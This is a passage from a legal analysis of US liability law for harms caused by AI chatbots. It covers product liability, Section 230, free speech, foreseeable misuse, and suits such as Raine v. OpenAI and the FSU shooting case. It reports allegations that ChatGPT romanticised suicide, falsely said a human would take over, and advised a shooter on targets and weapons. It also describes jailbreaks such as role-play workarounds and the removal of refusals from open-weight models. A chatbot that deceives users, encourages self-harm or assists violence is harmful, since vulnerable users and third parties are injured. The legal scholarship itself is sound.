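Ohio may be an exception. Dechert (2025) describes a suit by a driver who says he was hit by someone switching between the Uber and Lyft apps. In July 2025 a federal judge asked Ohio's Supreme Court whether the state's product liability statute abolishes ordinary injury claims over an app that is not a "product" under it. If it does, someone hurt by such an app would have neither a product liability claim nor an ordinary injury claim.

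### Product liability or negligence

According to Ramakrishnan, law professor Catherine Sharkey is probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. He quotes her argument that developers' choices could support a product claim. These choices include picking hyperparameters (the settings that control training), cleaning the training data and testing the model. On this view, a model is manufactured, and a court can examine its maker's decisions as it would a carmaker's.

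The usual reasons for strict product liability also fit a developer fairly well. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeals court asked whether the defendant could help make the product safer, might be the only company the victim could reach, and could spread the cost of compensation. A developer controls how its model is trained, may be the only defendant the victim can find if an anonymous attacker used the model, and can pass on costs through its prices.

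Ramakrishnan accepts that developers make the choices Sharkey describes, but worries that product law will focus jurors on the wrong ones. A model's parameters come from an automated process of trial and error, so they are "discovered rather than designed". If a developer gives its model sensible instructions but misses a hidden tendency that more testing would have revealed, the real complaint is that the developer tested too little. Asking jurors to weigh the cost of "an alternative design" may confuse them.

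This objection is weaker for refusals than for many other behaviours, because developers write the policy, choose the sample requests and set their classifiers' thresholds, all of which look like design. It is stronger when a model refuses nearly every version of a request but answers an odd phrasing that nobody had tried.

Human monitoring is harder to fit into product law. If an employee ignores a flagged account whose owner is planning an attack, the developer may have been careless, but that does not make the model defective. Even an automated monitor may not count as part of the product if it runs separately and watches all of the company's models. Ramakrishnan thinks liability should not depend on such technical details. OpenAI's account monitoring, which combines automated flags with occasional human review, would raise this problem.

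Many states let a plaintiff bring a negligence claim alongside a design claim, but the two can interfere with each other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that General Motors could not have designed its Blazer negligently if the design was not defective. Ramakrishnan fears that jurors who find nothing wrong with a model's design may give too little thought to how the developer tested, released or monitored it.

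Product liability also covers only commercial sale or distribution. It would not apply to harm caused by a model that was stolen from a careless developer or used only inside the company that developed it. An open-weight release without a commercial motive would almost certainly fall outside it too. It can still cover free chatbots, because the Third Restatement includes companies that give products away to promote other business. Courts could extend the doctrine to non-commercial releases, but because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, a hobbyist who built a small app on a free model might then have to pay for the developer's mistake.

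Because negligence can apply to all of these situations, Ramakrishnan argues that product liability can supplement it but not replace it, though he remains open to treating models as products. The choice between the two matters less than it may seem, since the main test for a design defect is close to negligence. In most states, someone injured by a commercial chatbot's failure to refuse a harmful request would be wise to plead both.

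### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts instructions for a bomb on a forum, a victim generally cannot sue the forum for publishing them. The law does not protect anyone who was responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

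A chatbot's answer is hard to describe as somebody else's information. The user supplied the question and other people wrote the training data, but the model composed the answer. The developer has a better argument when the model only quotes a web page or corrects the spelling in a user's draft. That argument weakens as the model contributes more, for example by choosing a method or adapting a plan to the user's circumstances.

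Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many early suits over conversational AI do not depend on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation rules and rejected a claim over false statements by ChatGPT, relying on OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce such errors. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a suit alleging that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she too applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later.

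Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeal court allowed a suit over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. Courts disagree about algorithms that recommend other people's posts. The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, allowed some claims over TikTok's recommendations in 2024, while a New York appeal court held in 2025 that Section 230 protects such algorithms. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, thinks this split may matter for AI that writes its own material. It may matter less than the firm thinks, because the New York court was worried about making platforms liable for third-party content. A court that agreed with it could still hold a developer responsible for text that no third party wrote.

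### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court awards of damages. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected their product liability and negligence claims against the publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check them, citing "the gentle tug of the First Amendment."

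The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. The court added that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot is much like the encyclopedia when it explains how to recognise a poisonous mushroom, but more like a tool when it writes a working program for a cyberattack.

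Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that wrongly says a mushroom is edible. It may have invented the answer or taken it from a database its developer supplied. He leaves open whether the First Amendment protects the developer, but argues that the result should be the same in both cases.

After Conway's ruling, the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued for protection. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) says that putting words together to convey an intelligible message is the essence of speech, and that using AI to do so doesn't change that. Speech protection matters more than product status. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that protection would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for unlawful incitement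 to violence.

Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that itself determines what is "hateful". It is uncertain whether the AI tool's decisions involve a human choice to express anything.

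One reply is that a reader may have just as much interest in accurate information about mushrooms whether a person or a machine wrote it. The argument continues in the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow disputes OpenAI's free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Whether leaving out a refusal is an editorial choice

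Under Barrett's distinction, the more careful developer would, oddly, have the better speech defence. A developer that writes a detailed policy and trains its model to follow it has decided which messages to exclude, much as an editor does, while one that releases a model with little refusal training has made fewer such decisions.

That defence should still be weak when the model's answer violates the developer's own policy. If OpenAI meant ChatGPT to withhold advice on suicide methods and ChatGPT gave it, nobody at OpenAI chose to publish that advice. Damages would penalise OpenAI for failing to carry out its editorial decision. OpenAI could still invoke its users' right to receive the answer, but it had decided that they should not have it.

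The speech defence should be strongest when the developer deliberately allowed the answer. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to tell a shopkeeper about methods of shoplifting. A lawsuit calling that answer defective would be much closer to *Winter*, because the plaintiff would be asking a court to punish a decision about what information people may have.

Other safeguards have little to do with any particular message. A court can require a developer to check ages or act on flagged accounts without deciding which ideas are too dangerous to express. Most of the design complaints Conway listed concerned safeguards like these. JURIST reports that Character.AI has since barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a ban that limits who can use the product without restricting its output to adults.

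Even so, liability for accidental failures to refuse harmful requests could reduce lawful speech, because a developer worried about damages might let its model refuse more harmless requests. American defamation law addresses a similar risk by generally requiring some proof of fault. That is a reason to be more cautious about liability without fault for a model's answers than for its age checks.

### Why appeal courts have not settled these questions

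As of early December 2026, no American appeals court appears to have decided whether a general-purpose AI model is a product, whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes, or whether the First Amendment protects that text. An immediate appeal in *Garcia* might have led to a ruling on two of these questions, but Conway refused the companies' request for one in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if they won.

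The case settled, so there was no later appeal. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to teenagers. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Her suit therefore produced no finding that the chatbot was defective, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges.

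A later decision makes early appeals on Section 230 harder. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in the federal social media litigation. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not make companies immune from suit, so they must wait until a case is over before appealing. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* notes that the judges did not decide whether the statute covers claims about design.

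The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from the federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A developer that loses a Section 230 argument in one of those courts will usually have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal. Many will prefer to settle, which would leave the question open for the next case.

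## When a harmful use counts as foreseeable misuse

A developer that cannot get a suit dismissed on those grounds can still argue that the model was sound and that the injury happened because somebody used it in a way the developer had forbidden. This defence is limited because, under American law, makers are expected to design for misuse they should foresee as well as for proper use.

### How misuse affects a claim

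To show a design defect, a plaintiff generally has to connect the injury to a use that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. Under comment m to the Third Restatement's definition of defect (section 2), sellers do not have to take precautions against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse". Under California's standard jury instruction on consumer expectations, CACI 1203, jurors decide whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would have expected "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". A jury can therefore find a defect even if the user did something the maker never wanted.

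California also lets the defendant raise misuse as a defence. Under another standard instruction, CACI 1245, the defendant must prove that someone misused or modified the product in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that this conduct should count as the sole cause of the harm. Few misuses meet the first requirement. A Michigan statute classes any use that contradicts the maker's instructions as misuse, but the maker remains liable if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The Restatement leaves each state to decide which side must prove what.

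Even when the misuse was foreseeable, many states reduce what the maker owes if the user was also at fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a driver using Tesla's Autopilot took his eyes off the road and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. A federal jury in Florida assigned him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla therefore owed about a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

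A product is not defective merely because its misuse was foreseeable. Under comment p, a user's conduct can be "so unreasonable, unusual, and costly to avoid" that the seller has no duty to design against it. The comment's example is a student who climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf and falls when a bar snaps. A chair maker could imagine this happening, but it does not have to make every chair safe to climb. An AI developer can make a similar argument about harmful requests that it could easily imagine but could block only by turning away many honest users.

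### From intended use to foreseeable use

Courts once let manufacturers defend themselves by pointing to a product's intended purpose. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, so General Motors had no duty to make its cars safer in a crash. Another federal appeals court disagreed two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors*, reasoning that crashes are foreseeable even though they are not a car's purpose. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* overruled it in 1977.

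Two suits over Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed, applied the same reasoning to software. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash in Wisconsin alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour. Snap had told users not to use the app while driving. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 only that Section 230 did not bar the suit, and left open whether the design was negligent. But the court treated the alleged encouragement to speed as Snap's responsibility as a designer.

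In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court held that a maker must take reasonable care to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, including risks from a third party's deliberate misuse. A driver using Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 miles per hour had hit Wentworth Maynard's car and badly injured him. A lower court had ruled that a maker has no duty to design against a user's intentional and wrongful misuse, but the Supreme Court rejected that exception. It did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

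In *Maynard*, one of the facts that made the risk foreseeable was Snap's warning against using the app while driving. Although warnings usually help a defendant, this one supported the allegation that Snap had known what its users might do.

### What developers can foresee

Like Snap's warning, a developer's usage policy can be evidence that the company foresaw a misuse. OpenAI forbids people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests it foresaw that some people would try. Developers' system cards provide more detailed evidence because they include failure rates on tests of particular misuses. A plaintiff can also ask for the reports of red teams, the testers who attack a model before release.

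Even rare misuses become predictable when so many people use these products. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one user in a million tried a particular misuse in a given week, it would happen about 900 times. A lawyer would struggle to persuade a jury that such conduct was highly extraordinary.

Whether this makes nearly all misuse foreseeable depends on how specifically a court describes the misuse. OpenAI knew that some users would talk about suicide, but it could not have known that Adam Raine would. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), California's Supreme Court said that judges deciding whether a duty exists should consider the general kind of conduct and harm, not the particular injury. This favours plaintiffs, but they still have to identify the right kind of harm. Proof that OpenAI expected suicidal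 users would not prove that it expected a user to murder someone. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to halt a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in favour of related state cases. The Daily Journal reports that one of his reasons was that a company's knowledge of the risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

Sometimes a developer also has information about a particular user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned. That argument would be harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven suits allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after the attacker's account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026).

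Ramakrishnan objects that a general-purpose model has too many possible misuses to guard against. This objection concerns the burden of preventing misuse rather than whether misuse is foreseeable. A developer can predict that some people who learn programming from its model will become thieves, but it cannot tell which lessons to withhold. Comment p allows a court to accept the objection while recognizing that the developer foresaw some misuse.

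A developer may foresee a request but not how its model will respond. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative system makes the choices it does. Developers could try to use this as an excuse. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane would counter that excuse by having courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI does not belong where its decisions could well harm people.

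A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves and having independent parties test it on a representative sample of real uses. Rane also wants data and code that others can check, and a review before anyone puts a vetted model to a new use. Her proposals deal more with how AI systems behave than with how users misuse them, and her worked examples are a self-driving car and a hiring tool. The proposals suit a chatbot less well, because a representative sample of its conversations would contain very few dangerous ones and the tests might miss the failures most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

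Her paradox is that the people best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to look for it. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about liability in general, and concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate. A company's lawyers have a strong reason to want fewer red-team reports if those reports could become evidence against it. The legal test limits the benefit of not looking, because it covers what a maker should have foreseen as well as what it did foresee. A developer that never tested for self-harm would have difficulty claiming ignorance when its competitors publish their results.

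### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI's response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents is the best-known attempt to use misuse as a defence for a chatbot. Their *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed in San Francisco, makes seven claims. Four allege defective design or inadequate warnings, under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and the losses Adam could have sued over had he lived.

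The lawyers call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, they say, OpenAI replaced that rule with instructions to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard, never to quit the conversation, and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

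That growth is fairly weak evidence, since a boy in a worsening crisis might have used the chatbot more under any rules. The alleged rule changes matter more to the misuse defence. If OpenAI wanted its model to keep talking to suicidal users, it had planned for these conversations and can't easily call them misuse. OpenAI may have had a good reason for such a change, because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. That reason would justify the design but would not show that Adam misused the product.

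In November 2025, OpenAI responded by denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings.

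The more than 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but also that the system detected danger each time and let the conversations continue. His parents' lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well he hid his intentions, because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reports. The company says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

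### Terms of use as a defence

OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, it cited terms that require parental consent for users under eighteen, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and tell users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes another term, under which users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

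These terms should protect OpenAI very little as a contract. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers do not bar claims for personal injury from a new product. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and an injured third party never agreed to the terms. A rule in the terms cannot replace a safeguard either, because comment l to section 2 requires a maker to design a danger out of its product when it reasonably can, even if it has warned about the danger.

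The terms could still reduce the damages, because a jury might find that someone who knowingly broke them is partly responsible for the harm. This argument is strongest against an adult who worked hard to defeat the safeguards. California jurors would compare Adam with a reasonably careful child of his age, and they may not want to blame a teenager for acting on the suicidal thoughts that the safeguards were meant to detect.

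### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve California suits, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's parents opposed it (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Murphy also paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over.

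Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. A ruling in those cases would not bind courts elsewhere. Bernard and Hendrix expect nine other state courts to consider many of the same claims in suits brought by Florida and eight other states.

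The defence will be stronger in some of these suits than in others. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that Zane Shamblin's parents claim ChatGPT romanticised suicide during a four-hour conversation just before he died. They also allege that ChatGPT said it was handing him over to a human, who never joined. If the chatbot repeatedly asked him whether he was "ready", as they claim, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that he hid his intentions.

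Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius to ChatGPT. His father's suit alleges that the chatbot then began introducing dark philosophical ideas that Mathias had not asked for. A user can't misuse a product by receiving something he never requested. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT agreed to schedule social media posts to appear after Mathias's death. Scheduling a post is harmless in itself, so this claim depends on what Mathias had already told the chatbot.

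### The comparison with sodium nitrite

Families have brought similar claims against Amazon for selling sodium nitrite, a food preservative that is poisonous if misused. In *McCarthy v. Amazon* (2023), a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit by the parents of two teenagers who had used it to kill themselves. He reasoned that the chemical was not defective and that both teenagers knew the danger, which was why they bought it. But in *Scott v. Amazon* (2026), a case brought by other families, Washington's Supreme Court held that a suicide does not automatically relieve a seller of liability for negligence.

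The reasoning in *McCarthy* would help OpenAI most against claims that it failed to warn users, since someone who asks about suicide already knows that it is fatal. It would help less against a design claim, because a developer can train a chatbot to refuse some conversations and continue others. Sodium nitrite that preserves meat can always be used for suicide, so a seller's main precaution is to restrict who can buy it. The families suing OpenAI also claim that the chatbot made the users' despair worse, a claim that does not apply to sodium nitrite.

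### How the defence applies to different requests

If a user asks openly for something the developer's policy forbids, the misuse defence should nearly always fail. The developer cannot call the request extraordinary, because it predicted the request and intended the model to refuse it. The developer can still argue that the user shares the blame or that the harm would have happened even if the model had refused.

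Disguised requests are harder because a developer can expect the disguise without being able to detect it. When a thief asks the same question as the shopkeeper, comment p supports the developer. The developer's position is weaker if the user revealed their real purpose elsewhere in the conversation. Adam's parents allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and sent it photographs of his injuries. If he did, a jury could decide that a later cover story did not justify answering him, even if it would have been convincing on its own.

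One view is that only a sophisticated jailbreak should excuse the developer. This is close to Stanford HAI's distinction between elaborate and simple prompting, and it fits California's instruction, because a trick that any teenager could stumble on is not extraordinary. eMarketer reports that the Raine suit describes safeguards that could be bypassed by workarounds as simple as role-playing a fictional character. Developers have known about role-play jailbreaks for years and train their models to resist them.

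A jailbreak's sophistication is an imperfect test of whether the misuse was foreseeable. Developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, so even a brilliant attack is foreseeable in a general sense, and once somebody posts it online, a person with no skill can copy it. A better reason to excuse a developer is that it could not have prevented the jailbreak at a reasonable cost. A court would then ask whether the developer had heard of the technique and how quickly it responded. The court would probably excuse a developer for failing to stop a new attack that took a professional team weeks to devise, but might not if the same attack had been published six months earlier.

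The law can punish the user without excusing the developer. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on AI agents that hire people to carry out crimes, Krook (2026) proposes new offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, but would still hold developers liable for public harm and systemic risks.

Stripping the safeguards out of an open-weight model resembles taking the guard off a machine, and US states differ on whether the machine's maker is then liable. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the maker was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". To avoid liability in California, the maker would have to show that the alteration was highly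 extraordinary. An open-weight developer would struggle to show this, because people routinely retrain published models to stop them refusing.

New York's rule has exceptions that could matter here. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard to continue, because the maker might have deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. A plaintiff would compare this with publishing a model's parameters so that others can alter them. The developer would answer that it invited people to adapt the model, not to remove its refusals. However, the same retraining methods can do both.

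The court went further in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard an employer had removed. It held that a maker may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design. Such a warning would add little protection against someone who deliberately strips a model's refusals, because that person already knows what is missing. It might help a person who later downloads the copy without knowing it was altered, if the warning is still attached.

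## When the user commits a crime against someone else

A developer may escape liability for a crime that a user commits with its model, even if it foresaw the misuse. American courts have long been reluctant to hold companies liable for other people's deliberate violence, and OpenAI is relying on that reluctance in suits over two mass shootings. But the older cases are an uncertain guide because they mostly concern products such as bullets and fertiliser, which cannot be designed to refuse a harmful request as a chatbot can.

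### Why makers usually win

In a negligence claim, a judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Section 19 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm helps victims, because it says a defendant can be careless if its conduct "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's wrongdoing. But comment h to that section recognises limits on duty, and section 7 lets a court deny a duty in a whole class of cases for reasons of principle or policy. Courts have often denied a duty when criminals abuse a lawful product and the victim sues the seller. They worry that such liability would have no natural limit, and that it would in effect ban a product the legislature allows.

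The duty is narrower still when the defendant did nothing to create the danger. Someone who fails to prevent a crime usually owes the victim no duty unless he has a special relationship with her or with the criminal, as a jailer has with a prisoner. Developers therefore have a reason to argue that they are being sued for failing to rescue the victim. Plaintiffs will reply that the model's own answers contributed to the crime.

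A defendant that broke a duty can still argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under section 448 of the Second Restatement, a deliberate crime is normally a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating such an opportunity and that somebody might take it.

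Weapon makers can also argue that a weapon that works as designed is not defective. In December 1993, Colin Ferguson killed six people and wounded nineteen on a Long Island commuter train, using Black Talon bullets, which open on impact into sharp petals that make the wound worse. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), a federal appeals court applying New York law rejected the victims' claims against the manufacturer, Olin, because the bullets did what it had designed them to do. The court refused to weigh the bullets' risks against their benefits because the risks came from the product's function, not from anything wrong with it. It also held that Olin had no duty to protect the public from criminals who used its ammunition. Judge Guido Calabresi dissented because he wanted New York's highest court to decide these questions.

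*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The victims alleged that ICI had made explosive-grade ammonium nitrate that was later sold as fertiliser, and that additives could have made it harder to detonate. Another federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause. It reasoned that very few people could obtain all the ingredients, mix them properly and set off such a bomb, so ICI had no reason to expect it. The product claim failed too, because the fertiliser was not dangerous beyond what its ordinary buyers, farmers, would expect.

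In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun and ammunition makers over criminal misuse of their products. Later gun cases often depend on that statute. It does not cover AI developers, so they have to rely on the older common law.

### Cases that go the other way

A locksmith who carelessly fits a faulty lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts, if the risk that someone else would act in a certain way is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was negligent, that act does not end the defendant's liability, even if it was a crime.

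This rule fits a missed refusal well. Developers train models to refuse requests for attack plans because some users might carry out the attacks. If a user does, the attack is the hazard that the refusal was supposed to reduce. But section 449 applies only to the argument about superseding cause, so a judge who decides that the developer owed the victim no duty will never reach it.

In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling material as dangerous as anthrax owes the public reasonable care to stop people from taking and spreading it. Robert Stevens, a photo editor, died in the anthrax attacks of 2001, and his widow alleged that the anthrax came from an army laboratory with poor security. The ruling did not establish that the army had been careless, and the government later settled.

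More recent suits concern products that were easy for criminals to exploit. Kia and Hyundai sold millions of cars in the United States without engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without its own key. Online videos then showed people how to steal the cars with a USB cable. Several cities sued over the resulting thefts and dangerous driving. The companies blamed the thieves, but a federal judge in California let the cities' suits continue in November 2023. Chicago sued Glock in 2024 over pistols that a small illegal attachment turns into machine guns. The city alleges that Glock had long known about the problem and could have changed the design. Glock can reply that other people make and fit the attachments, and it can also invoke the 2005 statute.

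### Which comparison fits a chatbot

Olin's best argument in *McCarthy* does not transfer to AI, because developers build models to refuse dangerous requests, while nobody can make a bullet that wounds only attackers. When a model helps a man plan a shooting, a court can therefore examine its failure to refuse, whereas the court in *McCarthy* had no comparable failure to examine.

Fertiliser is a better comparison when the request looks ordinary. A student who asks when the campus cafeteria is busiest probably wants to avoid the queue, and a model that answers him is about as blameless as a shop that sells fertiliser to a farmer. But the court in *Gaines-Tabb* relied partly on how hard it was to build the bomb, and a capable model can explain difficult steps and correct mistakes. If models make a complicated crime easier, a developer will find it harder to argue that few people could commit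 it.

The missing immobilisers resemble a safeguard that users can defeat with a simple, widely shared jailbreak. In both cases the maker could know about the weakness and fix it. The comparison favours plaintiffs too much in one respect, because an immobiliser barely burdens honest drivers, while a stricter model refuses some honest users' requests. Glock's pistols are closer to an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed. *Stevens* would fit best if a thief stole a dangerous model from a developer with poor security. It is a weaker precedent for a public chatbot, because the laboratory never intended the public to have anthrax.

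A chatbot that runs on the developer's servers is most like a shop assistant who can see the customer. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle and shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, leaving her paralysed. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for negligent entrustment if it sells a gun to someone it knows, or should know, is drunk. The shop could be liable even though the rifle worked perfectly, because the carelessness lay in selling it to him while he was drunk.

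A chatbot answers each request separately, and the conversation may contain far clearer signs of danger than a customer's breath. The developer can also stop serving the user mid-conversation, whereas Olin had no control over its bullets once it had sold them. The comparison with a shop is weaker on the question of knowledge, because a shop assistant's knowledge counts as the shop's, but no OpenAI employee reads most conversations with ChatGPT. Courts will have to decide whether a company knows what its software has merely processed. Plaintiffs may not need to prove that the company knew if they can show that it should have known, which they could argue from the systems OpenAI already runs to look for signs of danger in conversations.

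Some plaintiffs allege that the model pushed the user towards violence. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to listeners who caught up with a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had encouraged dangerous driving. The case is a useful precedent for plaintiffs who can prove that a chatbot encouraged an attack, but it is much less useful if the chatbot only answered a factual question.

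### Suits over shootings and killings

In the Florida State University case, the parties disagree about whether ChatGPT did more than answer factual questions. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student there, of killing two people and wounding six in April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), they say ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most potential victims, which weapon and bullets to choose, and how well a gun would work at close range. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. The shooting took place near the union just before lunch on a weekday. PBS reports that she also faults OpenAI for not building in guardrails that would alert someone that the police might be needed.

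OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. Law360 reports that the company argues in its motion to dismiss that it had no duty to warn. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's duty to the victims.

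The argument about public sources mostly concerns whether a refusal would have prevented the shooting, and does little to settle whether OpenAI owed the victims any care. The order and context of Ikner's requests matter more to that second question than whether each answer was on the internet. Questions about crowds and about short-range guns are innocent enough separately, but a careful seller should worry about someone who asks both in the same conversation. If Florida law governs the case, Joshi can cite both *Stevens* and *Kitchen*. She would have a stronger case arguing that ChatGPT should have stopped answering than that OpenAI should have called the police, because the first argument is about OpenAI's own conduct and the second is about a duty to step in against someone else.

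Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company spurred young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, he asked a court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide the merits of the case.

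The state relies partly on consumer-protection law, which mainly covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may avoid some of the difficulty of proving that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular shooting victim. But the order it wants is much broader than what an injured person would normally get. A judge would have to decide which guardrails are good enough and who counts as a third party.

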